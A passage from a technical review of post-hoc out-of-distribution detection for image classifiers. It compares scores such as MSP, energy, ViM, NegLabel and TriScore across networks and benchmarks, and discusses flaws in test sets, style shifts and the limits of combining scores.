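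SCALE is 8 points better than MSP on ResNet-50 and 13 points worse on ViT-B/16. Part of the reason is probably that SCALE needs non-negative activations, a requirement Guglielmo and Masana identified. But plain energy has no such requirement and is still 9 points worse than MSP on ViT-B/16. Energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which ordinary training does not constrain, so that level may be less informative in these transformers. GEN, which uses only probabilities, beats MSP on all four networks, as do ViM and CADRef.

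How well a detector works depends partly on how the network was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* tested 21 detectors on 56 models that shared an architecture and training data but were trained with different strategies, such as data augmentation, contrastive learning and adversarial training. Many of the detectors did well with standard training but worse with other strategies. Detectors that use more of the network's internal features did better with those strategies.

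### Predicting which score will work

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, investigated what makes a score suit a classifier. They trained VGG-13, an older convolutional network, from scratch with three training methods, and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer. They used four training datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20, and Tiny ImageNet) and five random seeds for each combination of network and method.

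They then compared 20 scores on six anomaly sets, which they sorted into near, mid and far by distance from the training data in the feature space of CLIP, a separate model of images and text. For each group they looked for the scores that a statistical test could not distinguish from the best one:

| Anomalies | Most frequent leaders, VGG-13 | Most frequent leaders, transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, maximum logit | No consistent leader |
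| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel-PCA reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

CTM uses cosine similarity, and fDBD uses the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries. Reconstruction error measures how poorly the main directions of the training features reconstruct an input's features. The leading scores changed with both the network and how far the anomalies were from the training data. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of architecture, because only the transformer had been pretrained.

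Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute these changes to the geometry of the penultimate features. They described that geometry with eight measures of how close a network is to neural collapse, such as the spread within classes relative to the spread between them. Networks with similar geometry tended to have similar rankings of scores, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.68.

They used this relationship to choose scores for a new network. For each score $m$, they fitted a logistic regression on the VGG-13 results, which predicts from the network's geometry whether $m$ will be among the leaders. For a new network, every score with a predicted probability above 50% goes on a shortlist $C$. They tested the shortlists on ResNet-18 networks and measured the regret:

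$$R = \min_{m \in C} E_m - \min_{\text{all } m} E_m$$

Here $E_m$ is AUGRC, an error measure that averages the risk from wrongly accepted inputs over all thresholds. Regret is zero if the shortlist contains the best score.

| Anomalies | Regret, shortlist | Regret, always CTM | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 1.02 | 2.07 | 51% |
| Mid | 1.18 | 3.52 | 67% |
| Far | 0.39 | 2.40 | 84% |

CTM was the best single score to use everywhere. The comparison favors the shortlist because the formula counts only the best score on it, and shortlists averaged between 4.2 and 6.5 scores. Even a random list of five scores would often include one better than CTM. A user would have to pick one score from the list without knowing which is best. A comparison with a fixed list of the same length would show more clearly how much the geometry contributes.

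The method needs no example anomalies from the new network's setting, but the user must know whether the anomalies will be near, mid or far. When the choice was limited to scores computed from logits or probabilities, the method did worse than a fixed choice on far anomalies, with a regret of 4.99 against 3.77. It has been tested only from one convolutional network to another. The study is good evidence that geometry helps determine which scores work, but weaker evidence that a user can rely on geometry to choose one.

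### Vision-language classifiers

CLIP converts images and text into vectors of length one, and gives an image and a matching description similar vectors. A user can therefore build a classifier by listing class names, without any training images. Let $z$ be the image's vector and $r_y$ the vector for label $y$. The score MCM is the MSP of this classifier with a temperature $\tau$:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_{y \in \text{ID}} \frac{e^{z \cdot r_y/\tau}}{\sum_{y' \in \text{ID}} e^{z \cdot r_{y'}/\tau}}$$

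NegLabel adds thousands of "negative" labels, which are words unlike any of the class names, and measures how much probability stays with the known classes:

$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{y \in \text{ID}} e^{z \cdot r_y/\tau}}{\sum_{y \in \text{ID} \,\cup\, \text{negative}} e^{z \cdot r_y/\tau}}$$

Suppose an image has similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 with two known labels and 0.32 with one negative label. At a temperature of $\tau = 0.01$, its MCM score is 0.99 and its NegLabel score is 0.12. The negative labels are assumptions about which anomalies will appear, given as words instead of images.

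Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, report AUROC for both scores on the OpenOOD test sets, using 10,000 negative labels. The last row is their own method:

| Score | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 60.1% | 84.8% | 71.0% | 76.0% |
| NegLabel | 75.2% | 94.9% | 70.6% | 89.7% |
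| Online prototypes | 85.8% | 97.7% | 89.4% | 96.9% |

Negative labels raise AUROC by 10 to 15 points in three of the four tests, but they do not help with near-OOD inputs on CIFAR-100. This may be because NegLabel selects words unlike the class names, and such words may describe near-OOD inputs poorly. The gain is largest on near-OOD inputs for ImageNet, but NegLabel is still no better there than MSP on an ordinary ResNet-50, which had an AUROC of 76.0%.

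Hu and colleagues argue that text vectors represent images poorly, and replace them with prototypes learned from the test images. Images with a NegLabel score of at least 0.95 are used to update the prototypes of the known classes, and those with a score of at most 0.05 are used to update the prototypes of the anomalies. The method therefore adapts to the test anomalies during the test without seeing their labels. Users who meet few anomalies may gain less, because OpenOOD has many: 49,000 images in the SSB-hard anomaly set alone, compared with 45,000 ImageNet test images.

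### Familiar objects among the test anomalies

Flaws in the test anomalies can also distort a comparison. Some early sets contained resizing artefacts and black frames. In later sets for ImageNet, many of the supposed anomalies showed objects from ImageNet's own classes, a problem that *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) set out to fix. According to a summary in *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), such images made up more than half of some widely used sets.

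In-distribution (ID) images mislabeled as anomalies can greatly distort measured performance. If they make up half of the test anomalies, a perfect detector that accepts 95% of ID images also accepts 95% of that half. Its FPR95, with ID inputs as positives, is then 47.5%. Its AUROC is 75%, because it can separate the mislabeled half from the ID test images no better than chance. A detector could improve on these results only by rejecting familiar objects.

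Bitterwolf and colleagues built the NINCO test set to avoid this and cleaned subsets of older test sets. Many detectors did better on the clean images than earlier results had suggested. But many combinations of detector and classifier failed even simple "unit tests", so Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that most methods cannot be used reliably with arbitrary classifiers.

Balachandran found a related error in a test on scanned documents. The test treated memos as anomalies, although the classifier had been trained on memos and the detector's statistics included them. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 55.5% on this test, which rose to 93.7% after Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the classifier. A check for the same error on 24 standard pairs of image datasets flagged one pair, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Balachandran attributes this result to the difficulty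 of the pair, not to anomalies in the training data.

### Detecting image style instead of new classes

Test anomalies often come from a different collection than the training images, so they may differ in framing, lighting or style as well as in content. A detector can then do well without recognising that the class is new. To reduce these differences, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built the *ImageNet-OOD* test set from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-1K was drawn. They removed the known classes, along with their broader and narrower categories, and all living things, whose categories overlap in confusing ways. They then checked the remaining classes and images by hand, which left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

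The table shows AUROC averaged over 13 convolutional networks. In the last column, the familiar images come from ImageNet-R, which shows known ImageNet classes as paintings, cartoons and other renditions:

| Score | ImageNet vs. OpenImage-O | ImageNet vs. ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R vs. ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
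| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 35.0% |
| Nearest neighbor | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% |

On OpenImage-O, maximum logit, ViM and ASH-B beat MSP by 3.3, 4.3 and 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit beat MSP by 0.7 points, ViM matched it, and ASH-B did 0.3 points worse. The best of the eight newer scores there, which uses the largest cosine similarity, beat MSP by only 0.9 points. ReAct and nearest neighbor did much worse than MSP, perhaps because Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky used the settings recommended in the original papers for all 13 networks.

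The smaller gains need not be due to style alone, since the classes in ImageNet-OOD may also be more similar to the known ones. But three other experiments point to style:

- They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into subsets and compared subsets at similar distances from ImageNet, measured with a separate network. Energy, ViM and ReAct detected the renditions of known classes more easily than the new classes.
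- They zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich that the classifier still labeled correctly. Its MSP had been higher than that of 99% of ImageNet-OOD images and stayed higher than that of 95%. For ViM and ReAct, the share fell from over 99% to about 61%.
- With untrained networks, which have no familiar classes, the scores should be at chance on every test set. They were on ImageNet-OOD, but they consistently flagged blurred images as anomalies and accepted noisy ones.

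The conclusion that newer scores barely improve on MSP does not hold for every method published since. SCALE, which was not in the comparison, beats MSP by about 5 points on near-OOD inputs for a ResNet-50 in the OpenOOD results. One of OpenOOD's two near-OOD sets, SSB-hard, also comes from ImageNet-21K. But the two benchmarks agree fairly well on the older scores. ReAct and ASH-B beat MSP by only 1 to 2 points on OpenOOD's near-OOD sets, and ViM is worse than MSP.

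Maximum logit's small gain over MSP comes from giving higher ranks to familiar images that the classifier mislabels, not from giving lower ranks to new classes. This improves AUROC when all familiar images count as ID, but does not help a user who wants to catch the classifier's mistakes. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky counted misclassified images as inputs to reject, MSP beat maximum logit by 2.8 points on the same images.

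### Familiar classes in an unfamiliar style

OpenOOD includes full-spectrum tests, which add images of known classes in unfamiliar styles to the ID test data. A detector should accept these images while still rejecting new classes. Zhang and colleagues found this a significant challenge for all current approaches, although training with data augmentation helped.

The last column of the ImageNet-OOD table is a more extreme version because all of its familiar images have an unusual style. Every AUROC in it is below 50%, with MSP closest to chance, so the scores rank ordinary photographs of new classes as more familiar than renditions of known ones. If half of the familiar images were ordinary photographs and half were renditions, the AUROC would be the average of the last two columns, or about 64% for MSP and 58% for ViM. A detector chosen for its high AUROC on standard tests may therefore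 reject more of the inputs that a robust classifier could have classified correctly.

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, proposed a measure called outlier-aware accuracy to account for this tension. They also tested new classes and new styles separately on ImageNet and found that scores sensitive to the length of the feature vector, especially maximum logit, still showed promise. Outlier Exposure, which trains the classifier on example anomalies, was nearly perfect on small benchmarks but performed poorly on the large one. Wang and colleagues attribute much of its earlier success to overlap between the training and test anomalies.

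Changes of style seem to harm detection less with CLIP. Hu and colleagues tested NegLabel with ImageNet-R as the familiar data and four far-OOD sets as anomalies. Its average AUROC was 94.5%, compared with 94.2% for ordinary ImageNet photographs. The test may have been easier because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, and it included no near-OOD anomalies. Still, the result suggests that post-hoc detection does not inherently fail on renditions.

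The opposite problem is a new class in a familiar setting. If most foxes in the training data stand among autumn leaves, a cat among autumn leaves may look like a fox to the classifier. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, addressed this with a distance-based score that has no hyperparameters to tune:

1. Average the unit-length features of each class and assign every training image to the nearest average.
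2. Split each class into the images assigned correctly and those assigned to each wrong class, and average each group separately. Foxes on snow that look like wolves thus get an average of their own.
3. Reassign the images of each class to the nearest of its group averages, and recompute the averages. The score is the negative distance from the input to the nearest one.

On five datasets with misleading backgrounds, the method's average AUROC was 4.7 points higher than the second-best method's. The first method depends on the training data containing some images with unusual backgrounds.

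### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of score or test set. A detector should determine whether an input comes from a different distribution. They object that logit-based scores conflate two kinds of uncertainty. They also point out that feature-based scores measure only whether the features are unusual, and an input from a new class can have ordinary features.

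They divide the failures of feature-based scores into two kinds. In the first, the network has not learned the features needed to tell new classes from known ones. They trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats' features, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%.

To measure this kind of failure on ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ID images from those of a particular anomaly set. They call it an oracle because it is trained on examples of the anomalies, which a detector would have to find without having been trained on them. They treat whatever the oracle misses as an irreducible error of the features.

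In the second kind of failure, the useful features exist but the detector cannot identify them. Li and colleagues used the anomalies to choose which directions in feature space the Mahalanobis distance would use, which raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set of anomalies were not the best for others. With a vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist images. These results from real classifiers show the dependence on the anomalies that the theory predicts.

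Larger models reduce both problems only slowly. Even DINOv2, a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, had an irreducible error of just over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and the best of six detectors performed well below the oracle. Adding an "unknown" class during training also has limits. A network trained with cups and skyscrapers as examples of that class recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice.

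The best reply to this argument is that a score can work well without a guarantee, even if it measures the wrong quantity, as long as that quantity usually changes when the class does. ViM, for example, reached an AUROC of 96% on unfamiliar plankton, even though these were near-OOD inputs. An irreducible error of about 5% also means that the oracle reached an AUROC of almost 95%, so DINOv2's features contained most of the information needed. A more flexible detector might extract more than this linear oracle did, so the error is not strictly irreducible.

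The oracle knows the anomalies, and no method without that knowledge could match it on every set. Li and colleagues accept that generative models, which estimate the density of the inputs directly, also have fundamental limitations. The gap is therefore largely due to not knowing the anomalies in advance, not to a defect peculiar to classifiers.

Some of the evidence also depends on what counts as an anomaly. At the usual threshold, a language model trained on one collection of sentence pairs accepted more than 95% of pairs from another, SNLI. But SNLI has the same three labels as the training collection, so its pairs are in-distribution by the class-based definition, and a full-spectrum test would count accepting them as correct.

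Balachandran considers the two lines of criticism complementary. The low scores on memos came from a faulty test and disappeared once the test was fixed. In 19 corrected settings, however, a classifier trained with labeled anomalies separated them from ID data with an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector fitted only on ID data did as well. This supports Li and colleagues' point that the information can be present even when a detector cannot find it.

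### Combining several scores

If different scores fail on different anomalies, a combination might fail less often. Suppose two independent, normally distributed scores each separate familiar inputs from anomalies by one standard deviation. Each has an AUROC of 76%, and their sum has 84%. If the second score is uninformative, the sum has only 69%, which is worse than the first score alone. If the two scores always agree, adding them changes nothing. A combination therefore helps only if its parts are informative on the classifier in use and make partly different mistakes.

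*Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Rakotoarivony, 2025) combines six existing scoring functions with two existing methods that edit the features before scoring, as ReAct does. The paper gives a proof that merging detectors improves detection, though the example above shows that any such proof must assume something about the scores. In a comparison with 16 other detectors, the ensemble was consistently among the best across models and datasets, and its performance varied little with its hyperparameters. Having so many components makes it harder to tell which ones a user could leave out on a new classifier.

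Li and colleagues had less success with a simpler combination, in which they added the normalised Mahalanobis distance to MSP. This helped some networks detect textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM did not consistently beat both of these scores either. When the features of familiar images and anomalies overlap, the logits computed from them overlap too, so both parts of the combination fail.

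TriScore, by Gursoy and Mansard, combines three signals of an anomaly:

- **Energy.** The negative energy score, computed after subtracting each class's average logit over ID images.
- **Fragility.** An estimate of how small a change in the features would make the top class lose its lead. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the top logit and the average of the next four, the squared size of that change is roughly $\Delta^2 / \lVert \nabla_h \Delta \rVert^2$. A smaller value means a more fragile prediction.
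- **Inconsistency.** How much the class probabilities change when the image is flipped or slightly cropped.

TriScore standardises each signal on ID images, so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. It then combines the standardised signals $a_j$ with weights that depend on the input:

$$S_{\text{Tri}}(x) = -\sum_j w_j\, a_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{r_j/0.6}}{\sum_i e^{r_i/0.6}}, \qquad r_j = \max(0,\, a_j - \kappa_j)$$

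The level $\kappa_j$ is the 90th percentile of the signal on ID images for energy and the 70th for the other two signals. A signal above its level gets more weight. If the signals are normally distributed and an input has a value of 3 for energy and 0 for the other two, the weighted sum is about 2.7, compared with 1.0 for a simple average. Setting up TriScore requires no anomalies.

Gursoy and Mansard designed it mainly to detect adversarial images, which are ImageNet photographs altered to mislead the classifier. Averaged over ten attacks, it had the highest AUROC on all four networks:

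| Network | TriScore | Best earlier score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62.1% | 60.4% (PRO) |
| RegNet | 72.0% | 71.1% (PRO) |
| ViT-B/16 | 63.1% | 62.0% (GEN) |
| Swin-T | 65.9% | 65.4% (GEN) |

PRO searches around each image for a small change that makes it look more anomalous. The gains over the best earlier score are small, and detection remains weak. To catch 95% of the adversarial images, TriScore would have to flag between 71% and 89% of ordinary ones. The attacks targeted only the classifier, and TriScore is not robust to an attacker who knows about the detector.

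On the standard near-OOD and far-OOD sets, TriScore had an average AUROC of 82.7% over the four networks, and seven of the 15 earlier scores did better. Gursoy and Mansard point out that TriScore stays at or above 80% on every network, whereas some other scores drop sharply on one of them. However, six of the seven scores with better averages also have higher minimums than TriScore. GEN never falls below 83.3%. A simple average of TriScore's three signals, without the input-dependent weights, did better than TriScore on the standard sets. TriScore needs three forward passes and three partial backward passes per image.

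Combining its three signals does not always improve detection. On ResNet-50, the fragility signal alone detected adversarial images better than the full combination. Gursoy and Mansard suggest checking the signals on each classifier before use, but they have no automatic way to do so from ID data.

A combination fitted on example anomalies can also learn to recognise the dataset they came from. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) divides the gain from such combinations into a part that survives when the anomaly dataset changes and a part that does not. This split depended far more on the kind of information the combination received than on its number of fitted parameters, so even a simple combination can learn to recognise a dataset if its inputs reveal where an image came from. TriScore is not fitted on anomalies, but its results show that avoiding such fitting does not by itself make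 a combination better than a well-chosen single score.
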